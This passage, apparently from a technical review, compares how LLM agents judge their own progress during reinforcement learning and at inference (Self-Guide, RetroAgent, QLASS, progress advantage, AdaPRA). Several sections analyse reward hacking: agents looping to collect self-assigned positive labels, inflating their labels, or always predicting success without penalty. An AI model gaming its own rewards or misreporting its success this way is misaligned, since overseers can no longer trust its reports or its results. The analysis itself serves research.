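Wang and colleagues also tried DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose clipping rule lets probabilities rise further in one update than they can fall. Adding Self-Guide's guidance and reward took the 1.7B model from 32.0 to 56.3 percent on WebShop under GRPO, and from 72.2 to 78.1 percent under DAPO. DAPO alone therefore did better than GRPO with the full Self-Guide method. The gain from Self-Guide was 24.3 points under GRPO but only 5.9 under DAPO, which suggests that much of its largest improvement made up for weaknesses in GRPO.

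### When the reward helps and when it hurts

Wang and colleagues varied the schedule of the internal reward for the 1.7B model on WebShop, kept the labels' values the same, and found that timing had a large effect.

| Training on WebShop | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 32.0 |
| Guidance, with the labels at full weight from the start | 39.7 |
| Guidance, with no reward for the labels | 49.2 |
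| Guidance and reward, without the final reduction | 53.2 |
| Guidance and reward, with the full schedule | 56.3 |

Introducing the reward immediately lowered performance by 9.5 points compared with guidance alone. Results improved as the start moved later, from step 15 to 25 to 40. Reducing the labels' weight at the end mattered less, since the agent did better than with guidance alone even when the labels kept their full weight throughout.

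These results support the claim that early labels make a poor training signal. They also mean a developer has to choose a suitable starting point. A model that learns more slowly, or a task on which its judgement improves later, might need a different schedule. Wang and colleagues consider the exact steps less important than the schedule's overall shape, but going from step 25 to step 40 still made a difference here.

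They next asked whether the agent had to learn to judge during its own training, or whether a larger model could teach it beforehand. On ALFWorld, they trained a 1.7B Qwen model to write assessments, using a 32B model as its teacher. The student had to label a step after seeing only the attempt up to that point. The teacher then graded the label using the whole attempt, including the outcome. An exact match earned about 0.8, a near miss such as neutral for positive about 0.2, and the opposite label about −0.8.

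The student improved at this exercise, but the improvement didn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Training became unstable when the student's labels served as a reward, and any gains faded when the agent only read the student's assessments before acting. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed attempts the student had learned from and the changing behaviour of the new policy. The result is evidence against preparing a small guide once and then relying on it, but it is less informative about a reward model trained on outcomes and refreshed with new attempts, as in Choudhury's AgentPRM.

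In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the agent's guidance improved during training. They froze a 1.7B policy saved at step 40 of training on WebShop and gave it assessments from models saved at different steps.

| Assessments from the model at step | WebShop score | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.8 | 18 |
| 40 | 51.2 | 25 |
| 80 | 60.5 | 27 |

Later models gave the same policy more useful assessments. However, seven of the nine points gained in success came between steps 10 and 40, before the labels counted as reward. During that period, the environment reward alone trained the assessments, through their effect on the agent's actions. From step 40 to step 80, success rose by 2 points, while the score, which gives partial credit, rose by 9.3.

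The experiment also doesn't show whether the labels are accurate. The policy receives a reason with each label, and a reason such as "the chosen shirt is the wrong colour" could help it even if the label is wrong. Only the labels enter the reward, so better assessments don't necessarily improve the training signal.

### How guidance changes an agent's mistakes

Wang and colleagues also compared the mistakes in failed attempts with and without guidance. They counted an attempt as looping if the agent repeated an action at least five times in a row or spent half of its steps on one action. Guidance reduced the share of failed attempts with looping from 90.0 to 38.5 percent on ALFWorld and from 81.9 to 17.5 percent on ScienceWorld. Needless return visits and attention to the wrong objects also became less common, though only slightly on ALFWorld. An agent seems to notice that it is repeating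 itself more easily than that it has misunderstood the task.

On WebShop, guidance reduced the share of failed attempts in which the agent bought a product without selecting any required attribute from 69.1 to 21.6 percent. But the share in which it issued the same search at least three times rose from 17.5 to 67.8 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guidance made a weak model more cautious without teaching it how to compare products. The agent heeded its own warnings not to buy yet and went back to searching.

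The paper describes these agents as untrained, but the same analysis gives an unguided success rate of 49.3 percent on ScienceWorld, while untrained ReAct agents reach at most 9.9 percent in the main results. It is therefore unclear which agents produced the ScienceWorld figures.

### Extra rewards that preserve the best policy

Reward shaping means adding rewards to help an agent learn. A well-known danger is that the agent learns to collect the added rewards without completing its task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles to keep collecting the extra reward, without reaching the goal.

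Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1, and the potential is 0 while the cloth is on the countertop and 0.5 while the agent holds it. Picking up the cloth gives a reward of 0.5 and putting it back gives −0.5, so the agent gains nothing by repeating this loop.

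The extra rewards cancel over a whole attempt for the same reason:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every final state has a potential of 0, the shaping rewards over an attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). When γ is below 1, this holds for the discounted total. Every attempt from the same starting state receives this amount, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

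Self-Guide rewards each label separately, and nothing later cancels that reward. An agent could label every pick-up of the cloth positive and every return of the cloth to the countertop neutral. After one step to reach the countertop, a 50-step attempt allows 25 pick-ups, which are worth 2.5 at full weight. The nine-step run that completes the task earns at most 1.9 (1 for success and 0.9 for its labels), so the agent would earn more by repeatedly picking up the cloth and putting it back than by completing the task.

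An accurate judge would label the repeated pick-ups negative, as the prompt instructs. But this protection depends on the agent judging accurately, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even if the potentials are badly chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is not potential-based and say they phase it out for that reason.

Self-Guide lacks the subtraction that the guarantee requires. Its labels also depend on the earlier course of the attempt, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on the whole history of states. If the agent instead rated its overall position from 0 to 1 and earned only the change in that rating, it would earn nothing further while it stayed at 0.5 for ten steps. The progress measure of Xi and colleagues has a similar form.

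Even this change wouldn't fully restore the guarantee for a reward the agent generates itself. The original theorem assumes the potential stays fixed, while Self-Guide's judge changes with every update. Bahrpeyma describes an extension that allows the potential to change, which subtracts the old potential of the old state from the new potential of the new state. But an agent that chooses its own ratings could still rate its starting position as low as possible, making every attempt look like a large improvement.

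### The incentive to collect positive labels

The loop above is a mild example, because half of its steps receive no reward. At full weight, an ALFWorld attempt with 50 positive labels gains 5.0, five times the reward of 1 that Wang and colleagues state for success. The corresponding maximum is 3.0 on ScienceWorld and 1.5 on WebShop. Completing the task ends the attempt, so the agent can't collect any more labels.

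Suppose one agent finishes the cloth task in nine steps, seven others fail after 50, and all eight label every step positive. The success earns 1.9 and each failure 5.0. The mean is about 4.61 and the standard deviation about 1.03, so the success gets an advantage of −2.65 and each failure gets 0.38. With the environment reward alone, the advantages would be 2.65 and −0.38. The labels reverse the sign of each advantage without changing its size, so the update would teach the agent to avoid the successful behaviour.

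The actual incentive may have been weaker. Wang and colleagues write that the environment reward is "typically 1 for task success", but they built their experiments on a training framework called verl-agent. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced the framework, used a reward of 10 for success in its ALFWorld and WebShop experiments. If Self-Guide used the same value, the nine-step success would earn 10.9, far more than the 5.0 for a failure. The labels would then matter mainly in groups where all attempts fail or all succeed.

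Comparing attempts within a group gives some protection against inflated labels. If the agent labels every step positive and all attempts have the same length, each attempt gains the same amount and the advantages don't change. But failed attempts on ALFWorld usually run to the step limit while successful ones stop early, so labelling every step positive adds more reward to the failures. As with other added scores, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences, such as a single extra positive label among eight successful attempts. Since the update reinforces the labels along with the actions, the agent could learn to label more of its steps positive without acting any better.

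The schedule limits how long this pressure lasts. Self-Guide's labels count during only 40 of the 100 training steps, with full weight during 20 of those, and have no weight after step 80. Removing them at the end resembles PIES, a method that *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced for guidance of unknown quality. PIES gradually reduces the shaping reward so that, by the end of training, the policy that earns the most reward is again the best one for the original task, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains.

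Removing the reward restores the right objective, but the policy recovers only if the agent still succeeds occasionally. If an agent had learned to fill all its attempts with useless steps that the labels rewarded, every attempt in a group would fail. Without the labels, every advantage would then be zero, and GRPO couldn't correct the behaviour.

Self-Guide's agents clearly did not learn to stall until time ran out, since they solved between 89.8 and 96.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks after training. Smaller distortions are harder to rule out, because an agent might take a few unnecessary steps before finishing, or label doubtful steps more favourably, without visibly changing its success rate.

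### RetroAgent

In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead judges each attempt only after the attempt ends. It estimates what share of the subtasks it completed, states whether the attempt succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate becomes an internal reward, and the lesson goes into a memory from which the agent can retrieve it in later attempts.

For an estimate φ between 0 and 1, the internal reward is

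R_int = max(φ − Φ_x, 0)

The baseline Φ_x is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts achieved on task x. It is unrelated to the potential above. Suppose the agent finds, picks up and cleans the cloth but doesn't reach the bathtub, so it has completed three of four subtasks and φ is 0.75. If two of eight attempts succeeded in the best earlier group, the baseline is 0.25 and this attempt earns 0.5. Once a group has had six successes in eight attempts, the baseline is 0.75 and the same attempt earns nothing.

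The reward for partial progress therefore disappears as the agent gets better at a task. Self-Guide phases out its labels at fixed training steps, while RetroAgent reduces its reward as measured success on each task rises. The comparison between φ and Φ_x is rough, because φ measures how much of the task the agent completed in one attempt and Φ_x measures how many attempts succeeded.

RetroAgent also keeps the internal reward small. A success receives 10, and the agent's estimate can add at most 1. However, the method assigns this total to every step and then sums over the steps with a discount factor of 0.95. As Zhang and colleagues write the formula, a success in five steps receives about 45 and one in ten steps about 80, before any internal reward. This gives the agent another incentive to take extra steps. But a failure can never receive more than 20, and a success exceeds that by its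 third step, so failing cannot yield more reward than completing a task of ordinary length.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on WebShop in several ways to find out what each part contributed. They averaged each result over three runs.

| Training on WebShop | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7 |
| The same, with the real outcome in place of the agent's estimate | 75.0 |
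| The same, with the agent's estimate as internal reward | 79.7 |
| Discounted returns with written lessons and no internal reward | 78.6 |
| Estimate and lessons, with prompted reflection | 78.9 |
| Estimate and lessons, with trained reflection | 82.3 |

Discounting alone accounts for 7.8 points of the improvement. The row with the real outcome serves as a control because it keeps the baseline and the formula but removes the agent's own judgement. Using the real outcome barely improved on discounting, while using the agent's estimate added 5.0 points. Partial credit from the agent therefore seems to help more than a pass or fail result, though scores varied by about 3 points between runs.

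However, that estimate was only partly internal. In the prompted version, the agent knows whether the attempt succeeded and can compare it with an earlier attempt that had the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing attempts made the agent's estimates more accurate, as judged against GPT-4o's estimates of subtask completion. Without the comparison, the agent often gave attempts with some early progress almost the same score as complete failures.

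The written lessons helped only when the method for choosing them included a bonus for lessons the agent had seldom used, which kept it from returning to the same few. Picking lessons from similar tasks without this bonus lowered success from 74.7 to 70.1 percent, and also favouring lessons that had worked before gave 69.5 percent. Half of the attempts in each group ran without lessons, which preserved some variety. The trained agent still relied partly on the lessons, as its success fell from 82.3 to 77.1 percent when it couldn't retrieve them during the test.

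In the trained version, the agent must decide for itself whether it succeeded, and it receives a reward for being right:

R_reflect = R_env × 1 if the prediction is correct, and 0 otherwise

Setting the weight of this objective to zero lowered the success rate on WebShop to 75.8 percent, so learning to reflect appears to help the agent act. But R_env is 0 after a failure, so the formula doesn't reward the agent for correctly recognising that it failed, and an agent that always claimed success would lose no reward.

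Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the trained agent's predictions dipped early in training and then rose steadily, whereas the prompted version's accuracy declined as the policy improved. They take this as evidence that joint training preserves the quality of reflection. But accuracy could also rise just because the agent succeeds more often. An agent that always predicts success and succeeds 82 percent of the time is right 82 percent of the time. The share of failures that the agent mistakes for successes would be more informative than overall accuracy.

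RetroAgent did well on four benchmarks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the logic game MineSweeper. The table gives success rates for the 7B Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| RetroAgent, prompted reflection | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

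*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* introduces GiGPO, which uses only the environment reward but compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. On ALFWorld, GiGPO scored 13.5 points higher than GRPO, while trained RetroAgent scored 18.3 points higher than GRPO. Using the task's own reward more carefully may therefore provide much of the improvement that an internal reward seems to add on household tasks. The gap between GiGPO and trained RetroAgent is wider on Sokoban, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GiGPO solved little more than half as many of those puzzles as trained RetroAgent.

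With an 8B Llama model, training the agent's reflection raised success on WebShop from 71.9 to 80.5 percent and on MineSweeper from 52.3 to 59.9 percent, but lowered it on Sokoban from 39.1 to 24.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act, since both use the same parameters.

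## Which signal guides an agent better while it acts

Self-Guide gained more from the assessments that the agent read before acting than from the reward it earned for them. A judgement can therefore help during an attempt as well as in training, though a judge that works well for one may work poorly for the other. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-RM* that a reward model that can pick the best of several attempts at a software task does not necessarily work well in reinforcement learning.

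### Choosing among candidates or writing an assessment

An agent with fixed parameters can use a judgement in two ways. In selection, the agent produces several single actions or whole attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. In conditioning, a written assessment enters the agent's context and changes which action it is likely to take next.

An agent holding a dirty cloth might propose eight actions, six that go to the bathtub and two that correctly go to the sink. Selection succeeds if the judge scores the sink higher. With conditioning, the agent proposes only one action, but it first reads an assessment that the cloth is still dirty, which makes it more likely to choose the sink. Selection can't help when all eight candidates are wrong, whereas an assessment can lead the agent to an action it would otherwise hardly ever have proposed. But an assessment only helps if the agent understands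 it and acts on it.

Self-Guide needs two model calls per step because Wang and colleagues use separate prompts for the assessment and the action. The table compares this with selecting from eight candidate attempts at a 20-step task, assuming that every attempt takes all 20 steps and that a judge can score a finished attempt in one pass.

| Method | Calls that write an action or assessment | Scoring passes | Actions carried out |
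|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Assessment before each action | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Best of eight actions at each step | 160 | 160 | 20 |
| Best of eight finished attempts | 160 | 8 | 160 |

A call that only reads text takes less computation than one that writes it, although some judges write a critique before they give a score. Eight candidates can run at the same time, so selection may need much more computation without taking much longer. An assessment always delays the action, because the agent has to finish writing it first.

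To choose among finished attempts, an agent must first carry out 160 actions, so it can't use this method for irreversible tasks such as cancelling a flight. It can still choose among proposed actions, because the judge scores them before any takes effect, but it can't undo a wrong choice.

### Step values that guide a search

*SWE-Shepherd* (2026) trains a process reward model to score candidate actions for software agents. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. Its agent, a 7B Llama 2 model, first learns to imitate expert attempts. It then explores each training task as a tree, trying alternative actions during the first three to eight steps. It stops expanding branches that end with a reward of zero to save computation.

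Each action in the tree gets a value:

Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ max Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

The maximum is over the actions the agent tried next, and γ is 0.9. In the cloth example, putting the clean cloth in the bathtub is worth 1, cleaning it 0.9, and taking it 0.81. With Choudhury's averages, taking the cloth was worth only 0.5, because half of the attempts went wrong later. Using the maximum avoids lowering an action's value for later mistakes that guidance could prevent, but it can overrate an action that once led to success by luck.

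A second network, QNet, learns to predict these values. It is a language model with a small added network that outputs a number. At each step of a new task, the agent samples two actions and carries out the one that QNet scores higher. In one ALFWorld game, QNet gave a very high score to cooling a lettuce with the fridge and only 0.10 to closing the fridge. The agent without QNet kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps.

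The table gives average rewards, scaled to 100. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld columns cover unfamiliar tasks.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 63.2 | 64.4 | 38.1 |
| Imitation of experts, one attempt | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation of experts, best of six attempts | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

The best-of-six baseline chose among its attempts using the true reward, so it always picked the best of the six. It still gained only 2.2 points over a single attempt on ALFWorld, which suggests that the six attempts often failed in the same way. Guidance at each step led the agent to solutions that independent attempts missed.

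However, the QLASS algorithm that Lin and colleagues published also uses the true reward to pick the final result when it makes several attempts. An agent in real use wouldn't have the true reward. Comparing QLASS with best-of-six is fairer than comparing it with one attempt, because both methods could use the true reward and had the same budget.

QLASS also needed less generated text. It scored 70.3 with about 240,000 tokens, while best-of-N, the same baseline with a varying number of attempts, scored 68.4 with 400,000. The token counts cover the text of the attempts, so they seem to leave out the computation QNet uses to score candidates.

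Selection also depends on candidates that differ. On WebShop, the agent's proposals were so similar that Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the task to add variety. They did the same for the other search methods but found paraphrasing too expensive on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

### A score from the policy's own training

QNet has to learn from new attempts in every environment. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues propose a step score called the progress advantage, which needs no further training. It is a kind of implicit reward, a score computed from the ratio of a trained model's probabilities to those of the model it started from. Here, the trained model is the policy after reinforcement learning, and the starting model is the reference policy. A token gets a high score if training made it more likely in that context.

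Their derivation begins with a common training objective, which rewards the policy but penalises it for moving away from the reference:

E[Σ (r(s_t, a_t) − β log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)))]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Let V\*(s) be the most that the policy can expect to earn from state s onwards, after penalties. Q\*(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the expected V\* of the next state. In each state, the best policy therefore maximises

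Σ_a π(a | s) [Q\*(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each probability to zero gives

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q\*(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus starts from the reference and shifts probability towards actions with high values. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

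β log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q\*(s, a) − β log Z(s)

If this expression replaces the penalty in the sum above, Q\* cancels and only β log Z(s) remains, so V\*(s) = β log Z(s). The result is

β log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, which measures how much higher an action's expected return is than the best policy's in that state.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to clean the cloth or put it in the bathtub dirty. The Q\* values of these actions are 0.8 and 0, and β is 0.5. Then Z ≈ 2.98 and V\* ≈ 0.55, and the best policy cleans the cloth with probability about 0.83. The scaled log-ratio for cleaning is 0.5 × log(0.83/0.5) ≈ 0.25, which equals the advantage, 0.8 − 0.55. For putting the cloth in the bathtub dirty, it is about −0.55. Someone who knew only the two policies' probabilities could therefore recover both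 advantages without seeing a reward.

### Why the ratio is not the reward when outcomes are random

Earlier methods used the same ratio as an estimate of the reward itself. Rearranging the definitions shows when this works:

r(s_t, a_t) = β log(π\*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) + V\*(s_t) − E[V\*(s_{t+1})]

If every action has one fixed result, the expected value of the next state is its actual value. All the V\* terms except V\*(s₀) then cancel over a whole attempt, as the potentials do in reward shaping. V\*(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a task, so the sum of the ratios ranks attempts in the same order as their total rewards.

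In a random environment, the next state may be better or worse than expected, and these differences don't cancel. For example, an agent may make the same correct call to a booking tool in two attempts. If the tool works only four times out of five, it may fail in one of them. The call still gets the same ratio both times, although only one attempt succeeds, because the ratio measures how good the decision was and not the luck that followed.

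Oh and colleagues tested this with a 3B Qwen2.5 model that they trained themselves, so they knew the true reference. In the puzzle Sokoban, where moves have fixed effects, the score picked a successful attempt out of 128 for each of 64 starting positions. In FrozenLake, where the intended move works only 80 percent of the time, the score did better than random choice but far worse than a perfect pick.

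The choice of reference model also mattered. On Sokoban, replacing the true reference with the public base model gave a gain of only 4.1 points over random choice. Users of published models usually have to make this substitution because developers rarely release the exact version from which reinforcement learning started.

The proof also assumes that training found the best possible policy, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge can hardly be tested for published models. For training methods that limit each update by clipping and have no explicit penalty, they prove that a policy whose probability ratios stay close to 1 also stays close to the reference. This result is weaker than proving that the ratio equals an advantage, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

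Even an exact ratio would give the advantage for the rewards used in the original training, which may have been unrelated to shopping or airline bookings. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the score is useful for such tasks.

### How well the ratio picks attempts

Oh and colleagues had two models attempt each task eight times and used different scores to pick one attempt. The tasks came from WebShop, BFCL (sequences of tool calls), AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench (simulated customer service). The table gives the average success rate over the four benchmarks, in percent.

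| Way of picking one of eight attempts | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight, equivalent to a random pick | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Self-certainty | 29.0 | 51.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect pick (oracle) | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Progress advantage closed about half of the gap between picking at random and picking perfectly. Self-certainty, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities favour particular tokens, did worse than picking at random, probably because confidence partly reflects how common a piece of text is. In one airline conversation, the policy gave low probabilities to correct tool calls, perhaps because such strings are rare. Progress advantage largely removes this effect by dividing the policy's probabilities by those of a reference model, which also gives rare strings low probabilities.

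The benefit came from two of the four benchmarks. The next table compares progress advantage with greedy decoding, where the agent makes a single attempt and always chooses the most probable token.

| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B, greedy | Gemma4-4B, progress advantage | Qwen3.5-9B, greedy | Qwen3.5-9B, progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 19.0 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| AgentDojo | 48.5 | 43.3 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
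| WebShop | 32.0 | 45.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| τ²-bench airline | 34.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

On AgentDojo, one greedy attempt did as well as a perfect pick from eight varied attempts, so selecting by score used more compute and achieved less. On WebShop and the airline tasks, the varied attempts included many successes that greedy decoding missed, and selecting by score recovered a good share of them.

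The trained reward models in the main comparison came from other domains, so these results don't show that a trained reward model is unnecessary. ThinkPRM was trained on mathematical reasoning and WildReward-8B on conversations with chatbots. For a separate test on WebShop, Oh and colleagues trained a version of Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM on that benchmark. It reached 33 percent, compared with 35 percent for both progress advantage and the math-trained ThinkPRM-14B, and 31 percent for a random pick. With 100 tasks, each figure has a standard error of almost 5 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

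The choice of how to combine token scores also favoured progress advantage. Oh and colleagues tried 25 methods, such as averaging the scores within each step and then taking the lowest average. They reported the best method for each model and benchmark, but a user couldn't know in advance which method that would be.

As a check, Oh and colleagues also applied one fixed rule everywhere. Progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods in the best-of-eight test, but its average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, while ThinkPRM-14B averaged 3.38. Ranks don't show how large the lead was, and the researchers chose the fixed rule using the same benchmarks. The main text and the results table's caption describe different rules, so it is unclear which one they used.

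### Monitoring with an outside judge

Oh and colleagues also used the scores to predict whether a finished attempt had succeeded. The measure is the same as for Precog-RM: the probability of ranking a success above a failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. They included a stronger outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to predict success from the record of the attempt.

| Policy | Airline, Sonnet 4.6 | Airline, progress advantage | Retail, Sonnet 4.6 | Retail, progress advantage |
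|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.615 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.899 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.519 | 0.739 | 0.864 | 0.715 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.715 | 0.799 | 0.656 | 0.664 |

Sonnet was clearly better for three of the four policies on retail tasks, and progress advantage was better for three of the four on airline tasks. But the airline test has only 50 tasks, and its results are very uncertain. For Qwen3-14B, which solved 12 percent of them, the 95 percent interval for progress advantage runs from 0.44 to 0.96. With one fixed rule for combining token scores, Sonnet ranked first across both domains and progress advantage second. Oh and colleagues left Sonnet out of the best-of-eight test because of its cost, so the test doesn't show whether a strong outside judge would have picked better attempts.

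A signal is more useful for guiding an agent if it separates successes from failures early. On airline tasks, progress advantage did so from the beginning of the conversation. On retail tasks, it did so only near the end, when few actions remained. Oh and colleagues used progress advantage only on finished attempts, so they didn't test whether an agent can use it to choose its next action.

Progress advantage does not require training a judge, but it needs both versions of the model. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raises parameter memory from about 18 to 36 gigabytes. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

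A model can also use the score to judge another model's attempts. Gemma4-4B scored the airline attempts of the two larger Qwen models with accuracies of 0.754 and 0.727. The Qwen models reached 0.720 and 0.739 on their own attempts, so they had no clear advantage in judging themselves.

### Checking one's own answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-judgement with outside judgement more systematically. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks, which included mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles and factual questions. The models also labelled answers as correct or incorrect, checking their own answers, those of related models and those of models from other families.

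To find out whether checking helps, they calculated

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It is also the accuracy that a system would approach if it kept sampling answers until the judge accepted one. If p is the solver's accuracy, T the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate), then

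precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

With p = 0.5 and T = 0.9, a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers has a precision of 0.75, a gain of 25 percentage points. If it accepts 80 percent of them, precision falls to about 0.53 and the gain is only 3 points. A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. If a solver is right 90 percent of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time, but it adds nothing to the solver's performance.

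Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked them. Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families.

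Part of the explanation may be that strong models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such checking can explain a small gain, but not why judges accept more wrong answers as solutions become more similar.

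Post-training widened the difference. The Qwen models became better at solving problems and at judging other model families' answers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. This bias is especially harmful when a judge selects among candidate answers, because each extra candidate is another chance to find a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

Checking brought larger gains on mathematics, logic and Sudoku than on factual questions, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Self-Guide's prompting results may fit this pattern, since untrained assessments helped most on ALFWorld, where a judge probably needs less outside knowledge than on WebShop.

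These findings favour an outside judge for selecting answers. They don't establish whether one is better for guiding agents, because every problem required a single answer, and Lu and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks to future work. The judges also evaluated only finished answers. Even a biased assessment of its own progress could improve an agent's next action by reminding it of an unmet requirement.

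### Written feedback from another model

A separate model can write assessments too. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) pairs an agent that competes in data-science contests on Kaggle with a supervising agent. The supervisor checks the work every 10 or 20 turns and again when the agent tries to finish. It reads the agent's record and files, runs its own tests, and adds a message about the most important problems to the agent's context.

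In one contest, the agent had to recognise spoken commands. A wrong file path caused all 158,538 test clips to load as silence, so the agent labelled every one "unknown". Its record showed no sign of an error, but the supervisor inspected the predictions, saw they were identical and traced the cause. An assessment based only on the record, like Self-Guide's, would probably have missed the mistake.

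Naik and colleagues used an 80B Qwen model as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the supervisor. They also tried feedback from DataPRM, a 4B process reward model trained for data analysis, which can also run code. The table gives the average percentile on the contest leaderboards, based on the best of five attempts.

| Feedback during the attempt | Easier contests | Harder contests |
|---|---|---|
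| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| DataPRM | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| AdaPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The agent performed worse with feedback from the trained reward model, DataPRM, than with no feedback. DataPRM checks whether each step is correct, while AdaPRA also checks for problems that span many steps, such as settling for the first model that works. Training a reward model to score steps therefore doesn't necessarily make its feedback useful to an agent while it acts.

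More frequent advice wasn't always better. With one attempt at each easier contest, the average percentile was 48.4 without feedback, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10, and 52.7 with one every 5. Naik and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between giving timely advice and interrupting the agent. Self-Guide's agents rate their progress before every action, and Wang and colleagues didn't report testing a less frequent schedule.

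AdaPRA's gains don't come only from the supervisor's independence. The supervisor is a different and probably more capable model, it can run tests, and its initial criteria came from comparing stronger and weaker past attempts. Naik and colleagues didn't test the Qwen agent supervising itself under the same conditions. The supervisor also accounted for 75 percent of the cost of a run on the harder contests.

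### A test that would settle the question

The source of a judgement and the way an agent uses it are separate choices, and the four main methods cover each combination.

| Source of the judgement | Selection | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | QLASS | AdaPRA |
| The agent's own model | Progress advantage | Self-Guide |

None of the four papers compares all the combinations of signal source and use on the same tasks. QLASS and Self-Guide, for instance, differ in both where the signal comes from and how it is used, so comparing them couldn't show which factor caused a difference in results.

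A fair test would use one policy and two judges that start from the same model. One judge would be the policy itself, and the other would be a separate copy trained on the outcomes of the policy's attempts in the same environment. Both would give each step a label and a short reason. In one condition, the experimenters would use the labels to choose among eight proposed actions. In the other, they would show the agent both the label and the reason.

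The methods would also need equal amounts of computation. Choosing among eight actions at each of 20 steps would take 320 calls and passes, enough for roughly eight attempts with self-written assessments. Experimenters should therefore compare success at several levels of computation, counting what is used for scoring and for training the judge. For tasks with irreversible actions, they should allow only one attempt.

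Two controls would show whether the content of the assessments matters. In one, the agent would write a note of the same length without judging its progress, since extra reasoning could help by itself. In the other, it would receive an assessment from a different attempt. The experimenters would have to set all scoring rules beforehand, using separate tasks, and would need far more than the 50 or 100 tasks in the experiments above. Reliably detecting a rise from 35 to 40 percent takes about 1,500 attempts per method, or fewer if all methods are tested on the same tasks.

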